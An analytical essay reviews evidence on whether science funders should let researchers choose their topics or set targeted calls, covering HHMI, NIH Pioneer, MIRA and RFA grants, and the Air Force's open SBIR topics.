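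Two of Ricón's criticisms seem to rest on misreadings. The estimated increase in top-1% papers is 97% with a weighted difference-in-differences method and 43% with an unweighted one. Ricón considers the weighted estimate more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments, but Azoulay and colleagues consider the unweighted one more vulnerable. Ricón also dismisses an effect on the age of keywords as 0.027 years, when it is about 2.7%, though that is still small. Because the estimated increase in top-1% papers more than halves with a change of method, it is better read as a range than as "97% more".

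Data on the scientists whom HHMI seriously considered but rejected would help most in estimating the benefit of appointment, but Azoulay and colleagues had none. Based on their study, appointment probably changed what some scientists worked on, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Money, prestige and time

Even if the whole effect were causal, it would be the effect of the whole HHMI package, which combined the freedom to choose and change projects with more money, a famous name and a requirement that investigators spend at least 75% of their time on research. Azoulay and colleagues say that HHMI investigators produced no more per dollar than the controls.

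Money alone probably can't explain a doubling of top papers. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the NIH institute that funds much basic biology, has repeatedly compared its grantees' output with their funding. One analysis in its *Scientific Productivity* covers 2,938 investigators and finds a correlation of only 0.14 between the size of their grants and the number of papers linked to those grants. The typical number of papers rose with funding up to about $700,000 a year and then stopped rising. HHMI's money also replaced some of what its investigators would have received from NIH. According to Ricón, they received 1.35 times as much NIH funding as the controls before their appointment, but 0.82 times as much by the end of their careers.

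Prestige is harder to rule out. HHMI investigators trained almost five times as many later prize winners as the controls did, before any adjustment for differences between the groups. Azoulay and colleagues think it plausible that adventurous students and postdocs sought out HHMI laboratories. To the extent that they did, the appointment helped investigators by drawing talent away from other laboratories, and that advantage would shrink if a funder offered the same terms to everyone. Azoulay has said it is unclear how well the HHMI model would scale.

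The comparison is also out of date. Azoulay and colleagues describe the typical R01 as lasting three years because they averaged over grants going back to 1960, but Ricón finds that fewer than 10% of R01s are now that short. The formal difference in length between the two schemes is fairly modest. The expected difference is larger, because HHMI renews more than 80% of its investigators and their median stay is 16 years.

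### NIH's own experiments with funding people

NIH started the Director's Pioneer Award in 2004 for scientists with unusually bold ideas. Applicants submit their record and a short account of their plans, and winners get about $700,000 a year for five years. An evaluation summarised by Nintil compared 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with unsuccessful finalists, a group the HHMI study lacked, and with HHMI investigators, matched R01 holders and randomly chosen R01s. The evaluators counted citations and had 94 experts rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

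Overall, the Pioneers did about as well as the HHMI investigators, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and then the random R01 holders. The experts' ratings clearly separated the groups, with the top quarter of the matched R01 papers scoring about as well as the bottom quarter of the Pioneers' papers. The finalists are the most useful comparison, but they had slightly fewer citations than the winners before the award, so the panel had not chosen at random among equals. The gap looks wider to Ricón after the award than before it, which is consistent with the award having a real effect but does not prove it.

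Randomly chosen R01s costing the same as the Pioneer awards would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more total citations. The Pioneers' advantage was in their most cited papers, but the evaluation has no per-dollar figures for those. A funder that wants the most useful results in total should therefore prefer the R01s, while one that thinks a few discoveries matter far more than the rest might reasonably prefer the Pioneer awards.

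Of the 21 Pioneers questioned in an earlier evaluation, seven had changed what they planned to study, and six thought their project had failed. About 80% of the applicants who missed out still pursued at least part of their proposed research, using other grants or no funding at all, and 24% pursued all of it. The award may therefore have sped up or enlarged some bold projects more often than it made them possible.

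The Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which NIGMS introduced in the mid-2010s, comes closer to isolating the freedom to change projects. MIRAs and R01s both usually last five years and are renewable, and researchers propose the topics for both. Unlike an R01 application, a MIRA application has no specific aims, as ASCB's *MIRA at three years* explains. Applicants describe their record and the questions that interest them, and a single grant covers all the work that NIGMS supports in their laboratory. In exchange, they give up most other NIGMS funding. Grantees who switched had their funding cut by about 12% on average, according to AAMC's *NIH funds more long term grants*, although new investigators typically get about $40,000 a year more than under an R01.

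MIRAs also give researchers more secure funding. In 2021 NIGMS renewed 86% of the MIRAs that came up for review and 45% of the R01s, according to its *MIRA Renewals* (2022). Some of that gap reflects who was in the programme, because for the first two years NIGMS accepted established investigators only if they already had two of its R01s or one worth more than $400,000 a year. That rule did not apply to new investigators, and among them the renewal rate was 72% for those who had started with a MIRA and 33% for those who had started with an R01. These rates show how readily NIGMS renewed grants, but they provide little evidence about the quality of the research, because NIGMS decided the renewals itself and had set out to make funding more stable.

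*NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022) reports a comparison of MIRA holders with matched R01 holders. Established investigators with MIRAs published more papers a year, as did the earliest groups of new investigators. Later groups showed no difference, though they had had less time to publish. MIRA holders also applied for fewer grants from other parts of NIH, so the extra papers could come from time saved on applications rather than a change in the kind of science they did. Nobody seems to have checked whether MIRA holders moved into new topics, as Manso's theory predicts they would.

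The matching is another weakness. For a comparison of how often the two groups applied for grants, NIGMS's *Funding Outcomes* describes matching established investigators on race or ethnicity, gender, years since their first R01 and average funding, none of which measures the quality of their earlier work. If NIGMS matched in the same way when it counted papers, better scientists may have been more likely to choose MIRAs or to get them. Comparisons will become harder because the scientists still on ordinary R01s are an increasingly unusual group. MIRAs went to more than 70% of NIGMS's R01-type grantees in 2025 (Randolph 2026, *Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation*).

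NIH also employs about 1,200 principal investigators in its own laboratories, who do not have to win grants to cover their salaries. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* uses data on 1,594 projects in these laboratories and 97,054 outside them from 2009 to 2019. Per dollar, the outside projects produced more papers and citations, while NIH's own produced more work of clinical use. This is only indirect evidence about freedom. Azoulay and the economist Danielle Li say that NIH's internal funding passes through a decision-making hierarchy, so its scientists may have more security but less say over their topics than R01 holders. They also have NIH's research hospital nearby, which could account for much of the clinical work.

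### How much do ordinary grants hold scientists back?

Freedom to change projects is worth paying for only if scientists lack it. Fountain thought they had too much in the 1960s, and Ricón thinks many still have some. They often apply with partly finished work, then spend some of the grant on something else. Some Pioneer applicants went ahead without the award, which also suggests that scientists already have some of this freedom.

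Scientists themselves describe tighter limits. Fast Grants was a philanthropic programme set up in 2020 to fund Covid-19 research within days. Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, who ran it, reported in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021) that 78% of surveyed recipients said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. The question usefully separates freedom from extra money. But the respondents had all sought out an unusual funder, and they did not have to make the change they described. When a real award gave 21 Pioneers this freedom, a third of them changed their plans. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the Pioneers had already proposed the bold project they wanted to do.

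Complaints that NIH's reviewers are too cautious go back at least to 1976. Sampat recounts that an internal study team that year thought well of peer review overall, but noted that some scientists believed it favoured "traditional, conservative, orthodox research". Some observers blamed panels drawn from the scientific establishment, while the team thought limited funds were part of the reason for safe choices. NIH made innovation a formal review criterion in 1997, but in 2003 the National Research Council still thought risky proposals fared badly. It suggested funding them outside the normal process, through a separate authority modelled on DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. In ASBMB's *NIGMS to pilot new grant program*, on the launch of MIRA, NIGMS director Jon Lorsch blamed the constant fear of losing all funding for "a certain conservatism" both in the projects scientists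 take on and in how panels judge them.

The fullest statistical test is Packalen and Bhattacharya's study of vocabulary. It found that NIH favoured papers whose ideas had had at least seven years to mature over those with the newest ideas, and that its support for the newest ideas had declined over several decades. But NIH seems to have been more slow than unwilling to fund new ideas, since it funded papers with fairly new ideas more often than papers with old ones, mainly in basic science.

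A delay of a few years may matter little in an established field with other sources of money. It matters more where one agency pays for most of the work, because an idea may be abandoned before it matures. Most of the grants behind these papers were investigator-initiated, so letting scientists propose their own topics was not enough to get the newest ideas funded early. Scientists still had to persuade a panel of their peers, and they knew this when they chose what to propose.

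## Targeted calls and the cost of moving researchers to a new topic

RFAs have their own money and reviewers, so NIH can use them to partly bypass its cautious panels. Thomas Insel, a director of NIH's mental health institute, said the institute used RFAs to fund risky work that might do badly in ordinary review, to open up neglected fields, and to build programmes that unsolicited grants might not create. The economist Kyle Myers quotes him in the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, where other NIH staff describe using RFAs to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants.

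A research gap often exists because few researchers want to work on the topic or know how to. To fill it, the funder has to draw researchers away from their current work. Biomedical scientists who switch may need new equipment, single pieces of which routinely cost more than $100,000, and some of what they spent years learning becomes less useful. They may also prefer their current subject. Myers (2020) estimates how much money it takes to overcome these switching costs.

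### How far scientists will move for money

Myers studied 453 RFAs from 2006 to 2009 and the publication records of NIH grant applicants. He formed more than 20 million pairs, each matching one scientist with one RFA, and checked whether the scientist applied. The average chance that a scientist applied to a given RFA was about 1 in 1,800.

To measure how far an RFA lay from a scientist's past work, Myers compared its text with the abstracts of the scientist's papers. He used the algorithm by which PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature, suggests related articles. The similarity of two documents *a* and *b* is a sum over all the topics *j* they might contain:

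*Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)*, where *w(j, a) = λ(j, a) × √(1 / f(j))*.

Here *f* is how common the topic is in the literature, and *λ* depends on how often it comes up in the document. If two topics feature equally in both documents, the one that is a hundred times rarer adds a hundred times as much to the score. Two documents therefore look much closer if they both mention an obscure virus than if they both mention cells. The method compares vocabulary rather than skill, so a statistician who could start work on a new disease within a week might still seem very distant from an RFA on that disease.

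Myers then modelled the decision to apply as

*Entry = F(s) + G(p) + δn + γX + error*,

where *s* is similarity, *p* is the money set aside for the RFA, *n* is the number of rivals the scientist expects and *X* stands for other features of the call. Comparing the effect of money with the effect of similarity gives the distance a scientist will move for each extra dollar. The expected rivals have to be in the equation because a large pot attracts a crowd, and the crowd puts people off. Nobody records what applicants expect, so Myers predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the call's features and the scientist's similarity to it, and added up the predictions for everyone else.

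When similarity is measured using each scientist's closest paper from the previous five years, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity adds about 17.5 applicants per 10,000 scientists, compared with an average of 5.5. An increase of one standard deviation in the money adds 4.1. With other measures of similarity scored in standard deviations, the effect of similarity is roughly three to six times that of money. The response is also concentrated among the scientists with the highest similarity. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

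These estimates may somewhat understate how much money attracts scientists to a topic. NIH does not set the size of its RFAs at random, and it may offer more for topics that it expects scientists to avoid.

### A million dollars a year

The study's best-known estimate, from the abstract of its 2018 working paper, is that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* reproduces that abstract. The abstract of the published article has neither number, only the claim that even a small change of direction takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The published appendix repeats the fourfold increase but not the $1 million.

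A standard deviation is not a large change of topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine in the same animals, and one at an average distance would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The scientist would need the fourfold increase to be as willing to work on the DNA vaccine as on the dengue vaccine. A new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses would be another standard deviation away.

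A hypothetical call offering $40 million over two years could move 20 researchers by one standard deviation if it paid only the extra $1 million a year for each (20 × $1 million × 2). If a fourfold increase adds $1 million, the original grant must have been about $333,000 a year, which is not far from the first-year average of roughly $400,000 for NIH awards in Myers's data. A call that paid for the whole grant would spend about $1.33 million a year on each researcher, so $40 million would cover 15 of them.

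This estimate is only illustrative. Myers inferred the price of moving from which scientists applied for funding they might not win, and NIH never paid anyone a fee to move. The price is also an average, whereas a funder that needs 20 people will tend to attract those who can move at the lowest cost, perhaps newcomers with no laboratory to re-equip. Part of the price may reflect dislike of the topics rather than the cost of changing topic, since staff aim RFAs at areas that scientists have neglected. Finally, the data come from biomedicine, where equipment and training are expensive.

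NIH pays more for targeted work, but far less than four times as much. In the same research area and year, RFA awards were about 8% larger than open ones. Comparing awards to the same scientist raises the difference to about 12% over the life of the grant, or 22% in the first year. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019) gives a premium of about 65% from the working paper, so the size of the premium depends heavily on which awards are compared. Myers argues that if scientists could move freely, they would enter the better-paid competition until its advantage disappeared, so a lasting premium reflects the cost of moving. If his estimate of that cost is right, even a 65% premium would move scientists less than one standard deviation on average. Most RFA awards probably go to scientists who were already working on related topics.

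### Whether the winners change direction

Myers found that the papers of RFA winners were at first close to the aims of the call but moved away from them within a few years (reported in Mancuso and Broström, 2023, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*). Myers concluded in a working paper that lasting change would probably need "much larger, sustained levels of investments".

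Mancuso and Broström studied 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They measured how closely scientists' papers resembled the text of the call, before and after it, for winners, losers and similar scientists in the same fields who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners did not move detectably more than losers. Differences in how much winners and losers published afterwards did not explain this result. The lack of any extra shift among winners was especially marked for men and junior researchers.

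This may be because writing an application gives people ideas and collaborators, which they keep whether or not they win. The losers may also have found money elsewhere, as many unsuccessful Pioneer applicants did. Or the applicants may have been heading for the topic already, which matching cannot rule out, and in that case neither the call nor the money moved them. Under any of these explanations, the topics of winners' papers are weak evidence that a funder's grants redirected them.

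Mancuso and Broström also describe a study by Nicolas Carayol and Marianne Lanoë of a French funding agency, created in 2005, that ran both thematic and open calls. Papers from the open calls received more citations, while scientists funded through the thematic calls widened their circle of co-authors more. A funder may want these new collaborations if a problem falls between disciplines, and citation counts don't measure that benefit.

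Scientists sometimes change fields without extra money. Myers cites two studies led by Azoulay, one on researchers who died prematurely and the other on retracted papers. In both, scientists from neighbouring fields moved in afterwards, apparently because they faced less competition or fewer gatekeepers. If established researchers are keeping newcomers out of a topic, a larger grant may be a poor remedy.

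A shortage of researchers can also limit what extra funding achieves. In *The Direction of Biomedical Science*, Myers (2016) reviews work by Austan Goolsbee, who found that when US government spending on research rose by 10%, the wages of scientists in the areas it targeted rose by 4–5%. This suggests that some of the spending bought higher pay rather than more research. John Bound and colleagues later found no such pattern in better data on academic scientists, and suspected that Goolsbee had measured a general rise in graduate pay. Still, it takes many years to train a scientist, so a call that closes in a few months must draw mostly on people who are already qualified.

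### Why targeted grants look more productive

In the raw figures, scientists on RFA grants publish more than those who follow their own plans, though one might expect them to publish less if switching is costly. Sampat notes that the difference disappears once Myers controls for the scientist and the field, which suggests that it comes from who receives the grants and what they study.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a grant in field A yields ten papers and one in field B yields six, whether it is an RFA grant or an open grant. If three-quarters of RFA grants go to field A but only a quarter of open grants do, RFA grants will average nine papers and open grants seven. Targeted grants will look almost 30% more productive even though targeting has no effect on output.

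The two sets of applications in Myers's data did differ a good deal.

| | Open applications | RFA applications |
|---|---|---|
| Involve human subjects | 38% | 60% |
| Applicant has a medical degree | 30% | 38% |
| Applicant is a new investigator | 26% | 20% |
| Applicant's papers as first or last author before the decision | 17.5 | 17.3 |
| The same afterwards | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Success rate | 50% | 47% |

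RFA applicants and other applicants had published almost the same number of papers in the past, so RFAs did not simply attract people who had published more. The later counts cover both funded and unfunded applicants, and RFA applicants were slightly less likely to win funding, so the grants alone probably did not produce the extra papers.

Myers also used an instrumental variable to estimate how winning an award affects the prestige of the journals a scientist publishes in, measured by how often other papers cite those journals. Without further controls, an RFA award raised this measure by about 16% and an open award by about 8%, though the difference could be due to chance. After controlling for the project, the scientist and the group of applications competing for the same money, he found an increase of about 7% for both.

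The published abstract says that "more productive scientists" may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. That is a reasonable way for NIH to compare the value of two programmes, but a weaker argument for running more RFAs, because a productive scientist who wins an RFA grant might have been just as productive on an open one. The 2018 abstract more cautiously called the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research "quite similar". The result is evidence against a common fear about targeting, since the researchers who chose to apply seem to have lost nothing by it. It is much weaker evidence about researchers whose work was further from the topic, because so few of them applied.

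Neither solicited nor investigator-initiated grants have a clear advantage in producing patents. Danielle Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) sorted NIH grants by several signs of how applied they were, including whether NIH had solicited them through a request for applications (RFA), whether they concerned a disease or patients, and how complex an organism they studied. None of these signs was systematically related to whether a grant led to a patent or to a paper that a patent cited. Li and her coauthors concluded that knowing whether research is basic or applied may be of little use in predicting which grants will be productive.

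But patents are a poor test of many RFAs. In a recent one, *Implementation Science to Advance HIV Prevention, Treatment, and Care*, NIH asks for large studies of how to get proven HIV services into use in badly affected American communities. Such studies can succeed without producing a patent. Even when a grant leads to a patent, the patent may concern a different disease from the one NIH was targeting.

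### Disease burden and lobbying

A better argument for RFAs may be that they direct money to the illnesses that do the most harm. In 1996 the economist Gary Becker complained that the way research spending was divided among diseases was far from the best for society. Early studies of whether spending matched harm gave mixed answers, depending on whether they counted deaths, disability or cost. NIH's leaders dismissed these studies, partly because its institutes classified grants by disease in inconsistent ways. Using a common system that NIH introduced in 2008, Sampat and colleagues (2013) found that funding followed both deaths and hospital stays quite closely, with some evidence that RFAs and clinical research followed them more closely than other grants did.

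This is modest support for targeting. The studies mostly leave out scientific opportunity, and an agency that allocated money only by the number of deaths would spend heavily on diseases where nobody had a good idea of what to try next. Scientists also respond to need without being told to. In another study that Myers reviews, Bhattacharya and Packalen linked the number of papers on a disease to changes in how common it was, and found that scientists publish more on conditions expected to affect more people.

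The topics of RFAs can reflect lobbying by disease groups as well as officials' studies of the burden of disease. After campaigners won money for AIDS and breast cancer research in the 1980s and 1990s, other disease groups began to press Congress for "soft earmarks", requests in the reports that accompany spending bills. They also asked for RFAs on their diseases, arguing that a system run by scientists for scientists would otherwise ignore health needs. Deepak Hegde and Sampat (2015) used a change in lobbying rules to study the effect, and found that more lobbying for a disease was associated with more soft earmarks and more NIH grants for it. Myers says that the diseases Congress mentions are often the subject of RFA grants.

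Lobbying does not necessarily lead NIH to fund worse topics. Hegde and Sampat found that groups lobbied more where the disease burden was heavier and the scientific opportunities were better, so some of their influence pushed NIH towards topics it might have wanted to fund anyway. Diseases whose patients are poor or badly organised could still miss out on funding. NIH staff also dilute requests from Congress. When Congress asked for research on Zika during the 2016–17 outbreak, for example, NIH included a Zika vaccine in a much broader call for countermeasures against dangerous pathogens.

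### Fewer targeted calls since 2025

As part of its move towards parent announcements, NIH launched Highlighted Topics in August 2025, a central list of subjects its institutes would like to see studied. NIH's *Introducing Highlighted Topics* (2025) says the agency planned to issue fewer "unique and highly specific funding opportunities". Scientists apply to study a listed topic through a parent announcement or another broad call. The list differs from a set of RFAs mainly in its funding, since a topic "may or may not have dedicated funding" (NIH, *Highlighted Topics*).

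Jon Lorsch, who had earlier launched the MIRA programme, defended the policy on the agency's funding blog in March 2026. He wrote that targeted calls remain useful for specific gaps and urgent needs, but that their narrow scope can keep investigators from proposing unexpected ideas (NIH, 2026). He added that fewer calls do not mean fewer funded applications. In November the agency addressed its clinical trial calls in a notice titled *Simplifying the Landscape of NIH Clinical Trial Funding Opportunities* (NIH, 2026). It has not stopped using RFAs entirely, and in October it advertised a webinar for applicants to the HIV call.

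Ginexi, in *The NOFO Graveyard*, replies that targeted calls never crowded out investigator-initiated research, which has dominated NIH funding for decades, according to the agency's own figures. That weakens the case for cutting targeted calls, because scientists who disliked an RFA could nearly always apply for something else. It also means the cuts change how a fairly small part of the budget is awarded. Without money reserved for a neglected topic, applicants working on it have to outscore the whole field. In Myers's data, the average RFA application competed with about 24 others, and the average open application with more than 360.

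The effect of the change will be hard to isolate. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that the number of NIH awards fell in the 2025 fiscal year and again in 2026 in every category, including research grants and training awards. A 43-day government shutdown also disrupted funding. A fall in work on a neglected disease could therefore come from the loss of its RFA or from the general decline in awards.

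Highlighted Topics could still help settle the question the Swedish study left open. Only some topics on the list will come with money. If NIH published which ones do, along with anonymised data on who applied, researchers could compare how far scientists moved towards topics with and without money. The comparison would be most convincing if NIH chose at random which topics to fund, since otherwise the institutes will probably fund the ones they think most promising.

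## Specified and open topics in the US Air Force programme

The US Air Force has come closer than NIH to a fair test of whether a funder should specify the topic. In 2018 and 2019 it offered small firms two kinds of research award side by side, one for products it specified and one open to any idea, and scored the applications for both in the same way. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, used the scores to estimate how each kind of award affected the firms that won it.

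Both kinds of topic belong to the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Congress created in 1982. It requires federal agencies with large research budgets to reserve some of the money for small firms. A firm usually starts with a Phase 1 award to show that its idea could work, then competes for a larger Phase 2 award to build a prototype. If the military wants to use the result, it has to sign a separate contract and pay for it with money from outside SBIR.

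### Silver paint and unknown unknowns

The Air Force topics that Howell and colleagues call "conventional" came close to specifying the product, unlike an NIH request for applications. One was "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". Another was for a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft.

By the mid-2010s defence officials worried that too few firms with new technology were entering the field, and complained of "SBIR mills", companies that won repeated awards but produced little that the military went on to use. In May 2018 AFWERX, an Air Force office set up to find new technology, added an open topic that gave no direction about the technology, with the stated aim of finding "unknown unknowns". The open topic suited firms already developing something for the commercial market, and they had to look for a partner in the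 Air Force that might buy it. Because they could adapt existing work, these firms avoided much of the cost of changing topic that Myers estimated for academic scientists.

The open awards provided about $50,000 over three months, compared with $150,000 over nine months for awards on specified topics. The open awards were easier to win. In an average open competition, about half of the 275 applicants won funding, compared with two or three of the 14 applicants for an average specified topic.

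### Just above and just below the line

The Air Force had the sharp cut-off and the losers' scores that a regression discontinuity needs. Evaluators independently scored each application on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force added up the scores and, within each topic, funded the highest-scoring applications until the money ran out. Howell and colleagues then ranked the firms relative to each cut-off, with the lowest-scoring winner at 1 and the highest-scoring loser at −1.

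The method would fail if evaluators could raise a favoured firm's score above the cut-off. That would have been difficult, because they scored separately and often disagreed. For 81% of applicants, at least one component score fell on the opposite side of the cut-off from the overall score. Firms just above and just below the cut-off were also similar beforehand in age, size, patents and earlier funding.

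In simplified form, the model is

*Outcome = β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open + rank + topic + error*,

where *Award* is 1 for a winner and *Open* is 1 in an open competition. The effect of winning a specified award is *β₁*, and the effect of winning an open one is *β₁ + β₂*. For later military contracts the estimates are −0.086 and 0.200, so an open award raises the chance of a contract by 11.4 percentage points.

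The full data cover 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019. The main comparison uses 2,283 firms that applied for the first time between 2017 and 2019 and follows them until January 2023.

| Outcome after the decision | Effect of a specified award (percentage points) | Effect of an open award (percentage points) | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | −8.6 | +11.4 | 16.6% |
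| Venture capital investment | −0.6 | +12 | 9.2% |
| Any patent | −8.7 | +8.9 | 11.2% |
| Patent of above-median originality | −1.4 | +7.0 | 3.6% |
| Two or more further SBIR awards | +9.3 | −0.7 | 3.1% |

The open awards had large effects, but the estimates are imprecise and come from only six competitions. The true effect on military contracts could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 21 points. The estimates for specified awards are also imprecise, and those for first-time applicants alone do not rule out a modest benefit. In the full data since 2003, the estimated effect of a specified award on military contracts is −2 points, and a benefit of more than about half a point is unlikely. Specified awards had no positive effect before 2018 either, so the open topics cannot have caused the poor result by drawing away the best projects.

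### Openness or a different set of firms?

The method makes winners comparable with losers in the same competition, but it does not control for differences between firms that entered open competitions and firms that entered specified ones. Of the open applicants, 9.7% already had venture capital, compared with 2.3% of applicants to specified competitions. Open applicants were also more likely to be based near San Francisco, Boston or New York, and less likely to have had a defence contract. Such firms might have made good use of an award from either kind of competition.

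Howell and colleagues adjusted for each firm's age, size and technology, which barely changed the results. The gap between the effects of open and specified awards on military contracts fell from 20 points to 18.6. They also split the sample by age and found that the gap in contracts was larger among older firms, so the youth of the open applicants does not explain it. The gap in venture capital, however, was 22 points among younger firms and close to zero among older ones, which suggests that this benefit depends heavily on who applies. They estimate that unobserved differences would account for at most about half of the gaps in contracts and venture capital.

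Their second check looks only at the specified topics, some of which were looser than others. To measure this, they turned the summary of each proposal into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They averaged the vectors for each topic to find its centre, *c*, and measured how close each proposal *v* was to it:

*similarity = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)*.

A topic's non-specificity is the standard deviation of these similarities. It is higher when the proposals vary more. The open topics averaged 0.65 and the specified ones 0.21.

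Winning an award in the loosest third of specified topics raised a firm's chance of a later patent by 7.4 percentage points more than winning one in the tighter topics. The gaps were similar for highly original and highly cited patents. Nearly half of the gap in patents arises because winning in a tighter topic seems to have reduced the chance of a patent, by 3.4 points. The evidence is weaker for military contracts, because the advantage of looser topics is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the firms' characteristics. Looser topics had no clear advantage for venture capital.

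The index depends on what firms proposed, so it measures what the Air Force asked for only indirectly. One of the topics rated least specific was for a wearable device to detect chemical hazards, which most readers would call fairly specific. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), measured the calls directly in *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). Its analysts removed the identifying details from nearly 500 topics and scored them from narrow to broad, then added about 500 defence topics from an earlier report. At three agencies, more than a third of the solicitations labelled conventional were as broad as those that other agencies called open. A funder's own label is therefore a poor guide to how much it directs research.

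In the third check, Howell and colleagues studied 507 firms that had applied for specified awards before trying an open one. These firms were larger and better established than the usual open applicant. After adjusting for firm characteristics, winning an open award still raised their chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points and of a highly original patent by about 11 points. The effect on venture capital was smaller and uncertain. A working-paper version of *Opening up Military Innovation* also compares the open programme with two other Air Force reforms that drew similar firms but kept specific topics, and this comparison favours open topics too.

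Together, the checks make it unlikely that the mix of firms explains the whole result. But freedom to choose the topic may not have been the only cause, because the open competitions also pushed firms to find a possible customer inside the Air Force, which could lead to contracts regardless of who chose the topic. This explanation would also fit the second check, in which looser topics had a clearer effect on patents than on contracts.

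Evidence from the Department of Energy suggests that a funder can choose the field without losing the benefits. In an earlier study of the department's SBIR grants, Howell found large positive effects even though the department set the topics. Those topics typically covered a whole part of the energy industry, such as geothermal technology. The department also attracts more new firms than the military does, which may explain some of the difference in results. Still, the Air Force results are much stronger evidence against specifying a product than against choosing a field.

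### The trade association's objections

The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC), a trade association for small technology firms, wanted the Air Force to reverse its planned split of 80% of the money for open topics and 20% for specified ones. It has an interest in the outcome, since established SBIR firms had done well under the system it was defending. The other side has interests too. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid adviser to the Department of Defense. A group representing venture-backed startups has supported a cap on how much any one company can earn from SBIR, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SBIR Contracts, On Hold During Shutdown, Face Long-Term Risk*.

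SBTC objected to an early version of the study because many open winners probably had investors already and would have raised more money anyway, and it suggested controlling for this. The later version controls for earlier investment, contracts and patents, and the gap in venture capital remains at about 12 points. Comparing winners with narrow losers had already dealt with much of the problem, because firms with investors were about equally common in both groups.

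SBTC also pointed out that 32.4% of firms in the specified competitions later won military contracts, compared with 14.8% in the open ones. But these averages include firms that lost the competitions, so they don't measure the effect of winning. Suppose that in one programme 32% of winners and 32% of narrow losers get contracts, while in another 20% of winners and 10% of narrow losers do. A larger share of firms in the first programme get contracts, but only the second programme's awards improve a firm's chance of getting one.

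SBTC prefers to judge the programme by Phase III contracts, in which the military pays to continue work that began under SBIR. The Air Force's spending on these grew from $392 million in the 2018 fiscal year to $855 million in 2020, then fell by a third in the first nine months of 2021 compared with the same months a year earlier. These totals combine the results of awards from many years and have no comparison group. Agencies also report Phase III contracts inconsistently, according to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026). The measure that Howell and colleagues use also has a weakness, because it counts any later military contract worth more than $50,000, even if it has nothing to do with the technology in the original award.

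The later evidence does least to answer SBTC's objection about time. SBTC doubted that technology funded between 2017 and 2019 could have matured so soon unless it was already nearly ready to sell. SBTC (2020) had already warned that the reform would favour commercial products over early-stage inventions and could leave the military with worse technology in the long run. The longer record of specified awards shows no delayed benefit on average, but no such record exists for open awards. A count of contracts and patents could also miss a rare invention that only the military would have paid for.

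The estimated effects also changed in size between versions, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. The early version put the gain from an open award at 5.4 points for venture capital and 7.5 for military contracts, compared with 12 and 11.4 in the later version.

### Repeat winners

Winning a specified award leads to more winning, as a comparison of winners with narrow losers shows. The comparison is needed because good firms would win repeatedly under any system. Among first-time applicants, a specified award raised the chance of winning at least two more SBIR awards by 9.3 percentage points, about three times the average rate. That estimate is only weakly significant, but the data for 2003 to 2016 show a clearer effect of nearly six points. Howell and colleagues call this lock-in and suggest that it could come from a firm's reputation or from staff who specialise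 in applications. They found no lock-in from open awards. Nearly all the firms that applied to the open competitions in 2020 had won nothing from the Air Force programme in the previous three years, though open topics had existed for only two years.

SBTC replies that no one calls it a failure when the Air Force buys repeatedly from its largest contractors. The National Academies also defend frequent winners. Firms with more than 50 Phase 1 awards in five years took 13% of the military's Phase 1 awards between 2012 and 2023, and they did better than less experienced winners at getting patents, private investment and sales to the military. The Academies recommended that Congress stop restricting firms simply because they have won many awards.

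These findings are compatible, because a company that wins 50 awards is probably a capable supplier even though one more award may change little about what it achieves. The Academies' comparison would help an official choose a reliable contractor, but the regression discontinuity is more useful for deciding where an extra award would make a difference.

### A funder that is also a customer

An open award of fifty thousand dollars does not pay for much research, and Howell and colleagues think that these awards worked mainly by connecting firms to a very large buyer. A firm could show the Air Force a use for its technology that officials had not thought of, then tell investors that the military was interested. Aevum, a company developing rockets launched from drones, won an open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. The award is unlikely to have advanced the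 rocket much in two months, but it may have made buying from Aevum easier for the Air Force.

This supports the argument that applicants know things a funder does not. But these firms mostly knew about technology they were already developing, whereas a scientist's private information may be a hunch about an experiment nobody has tried. The programme pays for applied work by companies, which can attract investors and sell what they make. A foundation that supports basic research has no procurement budget, and it may wait many years to learn whether an idea was good. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the researchers' article in Microeconomic Insights, suggests that openness may suit technologies with civilian uses and low barriers to entry.

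A funder that runs open topics also has to be able to judge the proposals it receives. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Department of Defense with an SBIR programme to run at least one open topic a year. Some of the smaller agencies told the National Academies that they received more proposals than they could review, struggled to find qualified evaluators, and got many ideas that did not fit their needs. The Academies recommended that Congress allow open topics but stop requiring them.

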